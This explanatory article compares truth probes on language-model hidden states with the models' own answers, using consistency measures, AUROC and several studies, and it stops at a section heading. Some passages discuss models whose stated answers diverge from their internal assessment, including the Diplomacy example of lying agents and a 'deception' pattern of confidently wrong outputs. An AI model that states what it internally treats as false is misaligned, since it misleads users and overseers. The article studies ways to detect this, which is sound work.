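# Whether truth probes on hidden states reveal more consistent beliefs than a language model's answers

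## What a truth probe and an answer each measure, and what counts as consistent

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The obvious way to find out whether it treats a statement as true is to ask it. Over the past few years, researchers have developed a second way. They record the numbers inside the network while it processes the statement and fit a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to those numbers. The probe and the answer can disagree, which raises the question of which, if either, better reflects what the model believes. Consistency is one test that applies to both, and it doesn't require knowing whether the statement is true. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should treat "Paris is not in France" as false and "France is the country where Paris lies" as true.

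"Belief" here means only the score or verdict that one of these methods assigns to a statement. Researchers disagree about the word. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) read a probe's output as a model's degree of belief but concede that it is hard to separate from what people commonly believe. *Not One Belief* (2026) uses a readout of the same mathematical form but disclaims any psychological meaning. Whether language models meet the conditions for having beliefs at all is a separate dispute.

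### Hidden states and linear probes

A model processes a sentence in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states. A probe usually reads one of them, typically at the last token. In these models a token's state can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's states can draw on the whole sentence.

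In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to find which hidden states to probe. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. After each swap, they measured how far the model's next-token prediction had shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps at the city's name had an effect, as expected, and so did swaps at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Swaps at the statement's last word and full stop also had an effect. Marks and Tegmark hypothesize that the states there store the statement's truth value, and for this model they read the state at the full stop in layer 15.

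A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is the truth direction, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the score. The constant b moves all the scores up or down together. Because σ(0) is 0.5, a probe with its cut-off at 0.5 classifies a statement as true exactly when w·h + b is above zero. Changing b therefore moves the cut-off along w but doesn't affect the order in which the probe ranks statements.

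Fitting w and b takes statements whose truth is known. One of the sets that Poulis and colleagues used has 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, with 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. The model processes each sentence once, the researchers store the hidden state at the final full stop next to the label, and the model itself does not change. Two supervised fits are common. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the labels most probable, which means minimising the average of −log p for true statements and −log(1 − p) for false ones. The difference of means needs no search. It takes the mean hidden state of the true statements and subtracts the mean of the false ones:

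w = μ_true − μ_false

That gives a direction but not a cut-off. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, put the cut-off halfway between the two means, so b = −w·(μ_true + μ_false)/2. Marks and Tegmark, like Poulis and colleagues, instead subtract the average hidden state μ from the data and fit a probe without b, which is equivalent to setting b = −w·μ.

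The two fits rank statements about equally well. Across four models and four writing styles, Mishra and colleagues got a mean AUROC (a ranking measure explained below) of 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference of means. But the two fits find different directions. Logistic regression tilts w away from any other feature that overlaps with truth in the training data, and Marks and Tegmark showed that this matters when one intervenes on the model. They added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one it gives for true statements, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch. For probes fitted to city sentences in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. Two probes that rank statements about equally well may therefore be measuring rather different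 things, and they need not be equally consistent.

### Four ways to read the output

An output readout is any estimate of belief taken from what the model emits. The readouts differ in how much access they need.

Reading a model's answer requires only the generated text. The answer gives only a verdict, and sometimes it doesn't give one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model for a one-word YES or NO on 1,200 logic problems, and 113 of the replies contained neither word.

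A user can also get a stated probability from text alone, by asking the model for a number. These numbers tend to be coarse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B write out its probabilities for "yes" and "no" on 960 questions. The answers took eight distinct values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

Calculating the yes–no margin requires the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token before it picks one. The margin is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If the model may choose only between those two tokens and always takes the more likely one, the sign of the margin gives the answer, and its size is extra information that the answer leaves out. Villuri and colleagues write the margin as m = u·h, where h is the model's final hidden state and u is the difference between the two tokens' output weights.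 The margin is therefore itself a linear probe, with a direction taken from the model's existing weights instead of fitted to data. Comparing a truth probe with the margin means comparing two directions, usually at two different layers, and two cut-offs.

The normalised probability, usually called P(True), is the probability of the affirmative token divided by the combined probability of the affirmative and negative tokens. The affirmative token is often not the word "true". Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, show the model a statement with the options "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect" and compute p_A / (p_A + p_B) from the two letters. Mishra and colleagues use "Yes" and "No". For a single pair of tokens, P(True) = σ(m), so it ranks statements exactly as the margin does, on a different scale. It requires slightly less access to the model than the margin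 does, since token probabilities are enough.

Each of these measurements includes a prompt, as do some probes. Marks and Tegmark gave the model a bare statement, whereas Mishra and colleagues read the hidden state after the question "Is this answer medically correct?". When a probe uses a bare statement and the output readout uses a question, some of the difference between them may come from the prompt. Mishra and colleagues avoid this by taking P(True) from the same prompt as the probe.

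### Negation error and paraphrase consistency

If p(x) is the score for a statement and p(not x) the score for its negation, the negation error is

|p(x) + p(not x) − 1|

The inconsistency is 0 when the two scores add up to 1, and it is 1 when a method scores both at 1 or both at 0. Without the absolute value, a positive value means the scores lean too far toward "yes" across the pair. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, take the absolute value within each pair before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

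The average error can mislead when the verdict matters more than the exact scores. Scores of 0.55 and 0.52 have an error of only 0.07, but a cut-off of 0.5 labels both statements true. Scores of 0.95 and 0.40 have a larger error, 0.35, but the same cut-off gives opposite verdicts, as it should. Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs whose scores fall on the same side of 0.5.

The negation has to cover every case the statement leaves out, so Imel and Qi built worlds with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Wording also affects the result, because a question like "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" to keep the two forms balanced. For the same reason, Li and colleagues keep the question unchanged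 and negate the statement inside it.

Sampling also adds randomness to a model's answers, but not to a probe's output on a fixed statement. Imel and Qi give an example in which two reports each come out as 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. The averages of the two reports sum to one, but the sums of individual pairs differ from one by 0.3 on average. Comparing a probe with sampled answers would therefore make the probe look steadier because of how the two were measured. To avoid this, the answers need to be decoded deterministically or averaged over many draws.

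Paraphrase consistency is the share of a statement's rewordings that get the same verdict as the original, so it is 0.9 if nine out of ten do. Imel and Qi instead measure how much the probability changes. Haller and colleagues add typos, scramble the word order or translate the sentences into French and Spanish, then check whether true and false statements are still separable. This test doesn't show whether each statement keeps its verdict.

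The paraphrase and negation tests can show that a reading is unsound, but not that it is correct, because neither measures accuracy. A model that says "yes" to everything has perfect paraphrase consistency, since its answer never changes with the wording. It also affirms every statement along with its negation, so its negation error is 1 on every pair, and it is right half the time on a balanced set. Imel and Qi point to the opposite case, a constant report of 0.5, which has no negation error and carries no information. A model that consistently judged true statements false and false statements true would pass both tests.

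### Why a perfect AUROC can hide inconsistent pairs

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Poulis and colleagues found values close to 0 when they trained early-layer probes on affirmative sentences and applied them to negated ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

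Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.6 to every false one, whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Its AUROC is 1 on the affirmative sentences and 1 on the negated ones. But one member of each statement-negation pair is true and the other is false, so their scores sum to 1.5, which is a negation error of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies both members of every pair as true. The first column of scores below shows this case, and the other two show the effects of small changes to it.

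| | Original probe | Cut-off moved | Polarity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| "Paris is in Poland" (false) | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| "Paris is not in Poland" (true) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Negation error of each pair | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC on affirmative and on negated sentences, taken separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
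| AUROC on all sentences together | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The original probe has a threshold offset, meaning that all its scores are too high relative to the cut-off. Two scores sum to one only if their values of w·h + b are equal and opposite, but here those values are 2.20 for true statements and 0.41 for false ones. Lowering b by 1.30, without changing the probe's direction, makes them +0.90 and −0.90. The scores become 0.71 and 0.29, and the probe is then both consistent and right every time.

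The last column shows a probe that responds to polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies) as well as to truth. Compared with the middle column, it adds 1.30 before applying σ when the sentence is affirmative and subtracts 1.30 when it is negated. The two scores in every pair now sum to one, and the two sentences get opposite verdicts. But the probe labels every affirmative sentence true and every negated one false, and its overall AUROC is worse than that of the original, inconsistent probe. So one probe can be more consistent than another and still have a worse AUROC.

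The negation error also depends on the probe's scale. Dividing the original probe's w and b by ten changes no verdict, but it shrinks the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.51 and cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.06. Schouten and colleagues rescale their probes to a common variance before comparing them, which partly corrects for this. They also combine the scores for a statement and its negation into ½(1 + p(x) − p(not x)), which sums to one across the pair whatever the underlying probe does. A low error is weak evidence of consistency when the scoring formula guarantees it. Probes trained to be consistent raise a related problem.

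Poulis, Haller, Mishra, Villuri and their respective colleagues nevertheless mainly use AUROC. It suits the question they mostly ask, which is whether hidden states contain information that separates true from false, but it does not measure consistency. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains a probe on affirmative sentences and tests it on their negations as a separate set. This does not measure consistency either, unless the results also show how the scores for each sentence and its negation relate.

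Accuracy is more informative, provided that affirmative sentences and their negations share a cut-off. A sentence and its negation get the same verdict exactly when one of the two verdicts is wrong. If a probe errs on 5% of affirmative sentences and 5% of their negations, at most 10% of pairs can be inconsistent. This guarantee no longer holds if each set has its own cut-off. Marks and Tegmark, for example, choose the cut-off for their output baseline so that half of the statements count as true. Centring affirmative and negated hidden states separately would do much the same for a probe. Both steps use knowledge of the whole set, which someone checking a single statement does not have.

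Real probes, too, can largely keep their ranking of statements while their verdicts change. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook-style sentences and applied them to the same medical facts rewritten as patient questions, clinical notes and slang. AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, so most of the ranking was preserved. But for one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, so a fixed cut-off would have reversed many verdicts even though the meaning of the facts had not changed.

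Outputs have this problem too. On the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, a 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES to all 1,200 proposed conclusions. Half were false, and 527 of the false ones were true conclusions with their polarity flipped, so the model affirmed both a conclusion and its opposite 527 times. As in the 0.9 and 0.6 example, the scores behind these answers still carried a ranking, and the model's yes–no margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. All the margins were on the "yes" side of the cut-off, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Comparing this model's answers with a probe's AUROC would mean comparing thresholded verdicts with an unthresholded ranking.

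The offset does not always favour "yes", and its direction can differ between readouts of the same model. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. When they read the answers from the model's first-token probabilities, it rejected both claims in 196 of 480 pairs, with a mean negation error of 0.293. When they used the probabilities the model stated, the mean error was 0.122 and the model leaned towards "yes", accepting both claims in 47 pairs and rejecting both in 10. The measured consistency of a model's answers therefore depends on the readout, and a probe may be more consistent than one readout and less consistent than another.

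The offset may not be constant, in which case one correction per model would not remove it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports small answer biases on arithmetic questions, 4.5 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.9 in GPT-5 mini. But in one model the bias changed from −12.9 points to +17.6 depending on the position the model had already committed to, so no single shift of the cut-off can correct both.

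## The view that probes read a steadier belief than answers

The case for probes starts with the fact that training doesn't always reward true answers. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written, much of which is false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI points out that the most likely continuation of a text isn't always the most truthful one. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, which Villuri and colleagues say favour fluent, confident and agreeable answers. Raters also can't mark down an error they don't notice. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that making models larger probably won't fix this, because the fault lies in the training objective and not in what the models can do.

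Unlike answers, hidden states are not rated by people, and keeping track of truth helps a model predict text even when the text is false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way this can happen, using a one-layer network. In the network's training data, true statements tend to appear beside other true statements and false ones beside false ones, so working out whether the first statement is true helps to predict the next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. It then learned more slowly to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions.

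Burns and colleagues give the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying. The agents' messages would be poor evidence of what they had worked out about the game, but their hidden states might show which messages were false.

Rewording a question doesn't change the underlying fact, but it can change a model's answer, which also has to fit the wording, the requested format and often the opinion the user seems to hold. If a probe reads the hidden state before those influences act, rewording should change its score less than it changes the answer. The probe should also score a statement's negation as false whenever it scores the statement as true. Burns and colleagues think few features other than truth would behave that way.

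Some evidence suggests that training on human preferences leaves the internal assessment largely unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the original versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions tuned to follow instructions. They fitted a truth direction to each version by the difference of means. The directions before and after tuning were highly similar, and a direction from one version could shift the verdicts of the other. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests did change.

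Tuning a model on answers can change its hidden states even though nothing supervises them directly, because tuning adjusts the weights that compute them. When Du and colleagues copied hidden states from an original model into its tuned version, the facts almost always carried over. Copying from the tuned version to the original often failed, which suggests that tuning had added new ways of representing facts.

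### Accuracy, prompt wording and a misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues tested the idea on six models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets. They turned each question in the datasets into a choice between two answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, and wrote about nine prompts for each dataset. The model read each question twice, once with each answer attached. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, fits a linear probe without truth labels by rewarding confident scores that sum to one across the pair.

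They compared the probe with the model's own choice between the two answers, after moving the cut-off so that half of the choices fell on each side. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The other five gave these accuracies, in per cent, with and without a misleading passage in front of the question:

| | Answers | Answers after prefix | Probe | Probe after prefix |
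|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 65.4 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Spread across prompts (standard deviation) | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The headline result compares accuracy, 71.2% for the probe against 67.2% for the model's answers. Without T5, the probe's lead shrinks from four points to just under two. The scoring also slightly favours the probe. Fitting a probe without labels leaves it unclear which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set. However, logistic regression with truth labels reached 83.7% on the same hidden states, so they held a good deal more information than either the probe or the answers recovered.

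Burns and colleagues also tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put the proposed label in the middle of the prompt and read both the outputs and the hidden states at the end. Nobody would normally look for the model's answer there, so the outputs were unlikely to do well. On Amazon reviews the probe scored 93.7% and the outputs 71.6%, which shows that a probe can recover information that is hard to read from the output at that position.

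The spread across prompts comes closer to measuring consistency. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, which was 3.2 points for the probe and 6.1 for the answers. But this measures how much accuracy on a whole dataset varies, not whether each question gets the same verdict under every prompt. If two prompts each give 70% accuracy but have no errors in common, the spread is zero, yet they disagree on 60% of the questions. If accuracy differs by ten points between two prompts, at least 10% of the verdicts must differ. The minimum inconsistency was therefore higher for the answers than for the probe, but the probe's actual rate could be anywhere above its minimum.

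The probe also had an advantage in this comparison. Burns and colleagues fitted it on all of a dataset's prompts together, after centring the hidden states separately for each prompt, and then tested it on new questions with the same prompts. They adjusted the model's answers only by moving the cut-off. Some of the probe's steadiness may come from being fitted on the same wordings used in the test.

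The misleading prefix, seven questions with absurd answers, was a more direct attempt to separate answers from beliefs. One of the answers placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The prefix was meant to make a model imitate the errors in its answers while its hidden states continued to distinguish right from wrong. This roughly happened with UnifiedQA, whose answers lost 9.5 points of accuracy while the probe gained 1.7.

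No other model showed the pattern clearly. GPT-J's answers improved after the prefix, and for DeBERTa the probe lost more accuracy than the answers did. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect to the absurd one, so UnifiedQA may have been reacting to an unfamiliar prompt rather than copying falsehoods. After the prefix, many of its most likely next tokens were unrelated to the question.

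The probe's placement also mattered. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The steady readings came from the encoder. A decoder probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the answers' accuracy, which fits the idea that distortion occurs late in processing. Reading hidden states is therefore not enough to make a probe steadier. All of these prefix results are also average accuracies, so a change from 82.1% to 83.8% could occur even if the verdicts on many questions changed in both directions.

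### Whether one truth direction works across subjects

If a probe detects a belief about truth rather than a pattern specific to one dataset, it should work on statements unlike those used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and applied them to statements about the meaning of Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, accuracy was above 95% with every fitting method they tried. The probes generally transferred less well in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

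Such a probe might detect plausible text rather than truth, since true sentences are often more predictable. Marks and Tegmark tested this with a probe fitted to non-factual text that ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. It did well on the Spanish sentences, where truth and probability are correlated, but worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable. Negated sentences are the clearest case, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false. The probes fitted to true and false statements must therefore use something besides plausibility.

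Their intervention on the hidden states also worked across subjects. The model had to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE, but the truth direction came from sentences about cities and their negations. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding this direction to the hidden states for false statements moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to the one it gives for true statements. Subtracting it from those for true statements moved the verdict 97% of the way to "false". The figures for the 70-billion-parameter model were 81% and 95%.

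This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the model's verdict depends on the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. But the evidence is slightly weaker because, in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for likely text also moved false statements 70% of the way, even though that direction is a poor guide to truth elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this, though they note that truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences.

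The intervention is also evidence both for and against the view that probes are steadier. If shifting the hidden state shifts the answer, then the answer normally follows the state on simple statements like these, and the two should be about equally steady. The probe can do better only if something interferes between the state and the answer. Marks and Tegmark did find that answers were a surprisingly weak baseline, even after they chose the best prompt examples and adjusted the cut-off.

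Probes seem to transfer much less well across a wider range of tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answer freely on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. Their probe predicts whether an answer is correct from the hidden state at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. When they trained and tested the probe on the same dataset, it did better than every output-based score they tried. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best output-based score.

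When Orgad and colleagues moved a probe to another dataset, it rarely beat a score calculated from the output probabilities alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense problems. They also counted a reversed ranking as successful transfer, so a probe that reliably ranked wrong answers above correct ones on the new dataset would have scored well without showing a steady belief.

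The two results are compatible because Marks and Tegmark used short, uncontroversial factual statements, while Orgad and colleagues included tasks with little in common. Poulis and colleagues describe the same split in later work, where truth directions transfer well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to harder question sets. The view is therefore most plausible for factual recall. There is little evidence for a single truth direction that also works for arithmetic and film reviews.

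### Correct answers that the model does not produce

A steadier internal assessment would matter most where the model's answers are wrong. To look for such cases, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest probe score. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was small where the model usually answered correctly, but it reached 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model was usually wrong or gave many different answers. These larger gains somewhat overstate the probe's benefit, because Orgad and colleagues defined the groups by the model's failures, which leaves its usual answer little chance of being right.

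Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define the idea more carefully. Take a question q with a set of candidate answers, some correct and some wrong, and any method S that gives each candidate a score. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that method, is

K = the share of (correct, wrong) pairs in which S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)

K is close to an AUROC calculated separately for each question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states has a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant. Like AUROC, K doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a better-placed cut-off for the probe can't explain a gap in K.

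They applied this to about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. A second model graded the answers. The output-based scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe.

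The probe had the highest K for all four kinds of fact in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40% over the best output-based score (equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70). The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so asking a model to check an answer can still recover a good part of what it fails to generate.

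The probe had an advantage over the output-based scores because only the probe was trained on labelled questions. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, books and products in the training questions out of the test. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, and these scored about 50%, no better than chance, while a probe on hidden states reached 64%. The probe therefore can't have learned the answers from its training, but it may have learned how correctness shows up for these four kinds of question.

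For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no correct answer had appeared in any wording and that the model had a less than 1% probability of generating the correct answer added to the candidates. Repeated sampling would not have been a practical way to get these answers. The benefit for ordinary use was smaller. Picking the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

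One of their examples shows that a correct ranking need not reflect a belief. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma-2-9B tended to answer BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, for a perfect K of 1, but it scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "Volvo" at only 0.080. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would reject every candidate. A high K therefore shows that the hidden state contains information favouring the right answer, but not that the model treats that answer as true.

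The example is also the closest this experiment comes to testing rewording, since a perfect K requires every wording of the correct answer to score higher than every wrong answer. The definition also averages K over paraphrases of the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question because the experiment already required a lot of computation.

It is unclear how much of the gap remains in stronger models. In a smaller test, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%, close to the figure for Llama, a smaller model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) find that frontier models encode nearly all the facts in their benchmark, and that many remaining errors are failures to recall them. Letting a model reason before it answers recovers a substantial share of these facts. Gekhman and colleagues had asked for only a name, so a model that reasons first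 may be able to state some of the knowledge they call hidden. *Structured but Silent* (2026) extends the search for such gaps beyond facts by comparing probes with models' own classifications of what capabilities a user's query requires.

### Few tests of a statement against its negation

These experiments support the view best on accuracy and ranking, but few of them compare a probe's scores for a statement and its negation. Gekhman and colleagues ranked rival answers to a question, and Orgad and colleagues judged the model's own answers. Neither tested whether a probe that accepts a claim also rejects its denial. Marks and Tegmark used negated sentences, but they report accuracy for each dataset, not how the two scores in a pair relate.

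Burns and colleagues scored both members of every pair, but combined the two scores into one verdict before measuring accuracy, using the same formula as Schouten and colleagues. If the probe gives the two versions 0.9 and 0.8, it has rated two incompatible answers as true, but the combined score is 0.55, which counts only as a verdict for the first. When the model itself answered, it also had to choose one label or the other, so the reported results could not show contradictions from either method.

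## The view that the output probabilities hold almost the same information

Some researchers argue that a model's output probabilities contain nearly all the information about truth that a probe finds in the hidden states, and that most of the apparent gap comes from how people read the output. Researchers fit a probe to hundreds of labelled examples, which also sets a suitable cut-off for the task. The model's answers usually get neither the examples nor the adjustment, and this difference alone can let the probe outperform them. If the argument is right, inconsistent answers often result from a badly placed cut-off, and we need not assume that the model has a belief missing from its output.

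### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this view in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared probes with the answer probabilities of older models such as GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were usually more accurate, but their lead varied widely. It was under one percentage point for GPT-J on BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions about short passages, and over 20 points on CREAK, a set of claims about well-known people and things.

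A probe's higher average score doesn't show how it differs from the output on individual questions. If a probe scores 75% and the answers score 70%, the output probabilities may strongly favor the wrong answer on questions where the probe strongly favors the right one, or they may just favor neither answer strongly on many of those questions. Liu and colleagues therefore plotted the probe's probability against the output's for each question and sorted the disagreements into three kinds: confabulation, deception and heterogeneity.

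In confabulation, one method is confident and the other is unsure. One of their questions is whether Sting, the musician, is a police officer. Suppose the output gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and the probe gives it 0.10. The output is wrong and the probe is right, but a slightly lower output probability would have led to the same answer as the probe's. In deception, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, say with 0.95 and 0.05 for "yes". The name describes only this pattern, which doesn't by itself show intent to mislead. In heterogeneity, the two methods do well on different questions. For example, the probe might be right about Sting and the output right about whether penguins can fly.

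Deception explained much less of the disagreement between probes and outputs than the other two patterns did, but it should be common if hidden beliefs explained the probes' lead. In most disagreements, at least one method gave a low-confidence answer. Combining the two methods also gave higher accuracy than either alone, which would be odd if the probe simply measured the model's real belief and the output was a distorted version of it.

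Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. The probes were better calibrated than the outputs, as expected, because they had been trained on many examples of the task and the model had been given none. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of examples, its outputs outperformed the probe. In a talk about the work, Stephen Casper, one of the authors, reported a similar result with a contrast-consistency objective in place of truth labels.

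The comparison with a trained model is fairer in one way, because both methods have now seen examples. But training changes the model's weights, which also changes its hidden states and what it knows about the task. The comparison therefore shows how good the outputs can become, rather than how much information they held before training. A stricter test would leave the model unchanged and adjust only the cut-off applied to its output probabilities.

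### Replacing the probe with a single cut-off

Villuri and colleagues ran that test on their logic problems, which use 30 forms of argument, each written in 20 subject areas. Each problem gives the model premises and a proposed conclusion, and the model must answer whether the conclusion follows. Half the conclusions are valid. Each of the others differs from a valid one by a small edit, usually a change of polarity and sometimes a swap of names or parts. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 problems, so its accuracy was 50%.

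A probe was fitted on 29 forms of argument and tested on the remaining one, with each form held out in turn. It reached an AUROC of 0.964, and its verdicts were right 89.8% of the time. The model's own yes–no margin reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any fitting. Most of the information was therefore still present in the output probabilities, even though none of it showed in the answers.

Next they fitted a single number, a new cut-off for the margin, and tested it in the same rotation. The best value was 2.93. Because P(True) = σ(m), a conclusion then counts as valid only if the model gives YES a probability above about 0.95, instead of 0.5. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

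A short calculation shows that 81% is about as much as this margin allows. Suppose that the margins of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Villuri and colleagues measured d as 1.72, which gives an AUROC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 80.5%, almost exactly what they observed. With the usual cut-off at zero, even the centre of the lower curve is about five standard deviations too high, so one would not expect a single NO in 1,200 questions.

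Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as the new cut-off. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, but the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after), so the examples mostly correct an offset. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, which is about equal to the probe's accuracy. No cut-off on the original margin could achieve this, so reasoning probably adds information.

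Larger models of the same family had much less of a gap to explain:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of freely written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
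| Probe's lead in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

At 8 billion parameters, the probe leads by only 0.008, and the interval barely excludes zero, with a lower end of 0.0001 before rounding. The 8B model's freely written answers have low accuracy for a different reason, which is that 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

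A small lead in AUROC can still matter for individual questions. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, against 93.2% for the answers, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model answered correctly. This resembles the heterogeneity that Liu and colleagues describe more than a probe that always recovers the model's better judgment.

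These results also weaken one argument for trusting probes, that training on human ratings pulls a model's answers away from its internal assessment. The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning, while the untuned 4B model had almost none. In this family, the offset seems to come from small model size rather than human feedback.

### How an offset makes a model contradict itself

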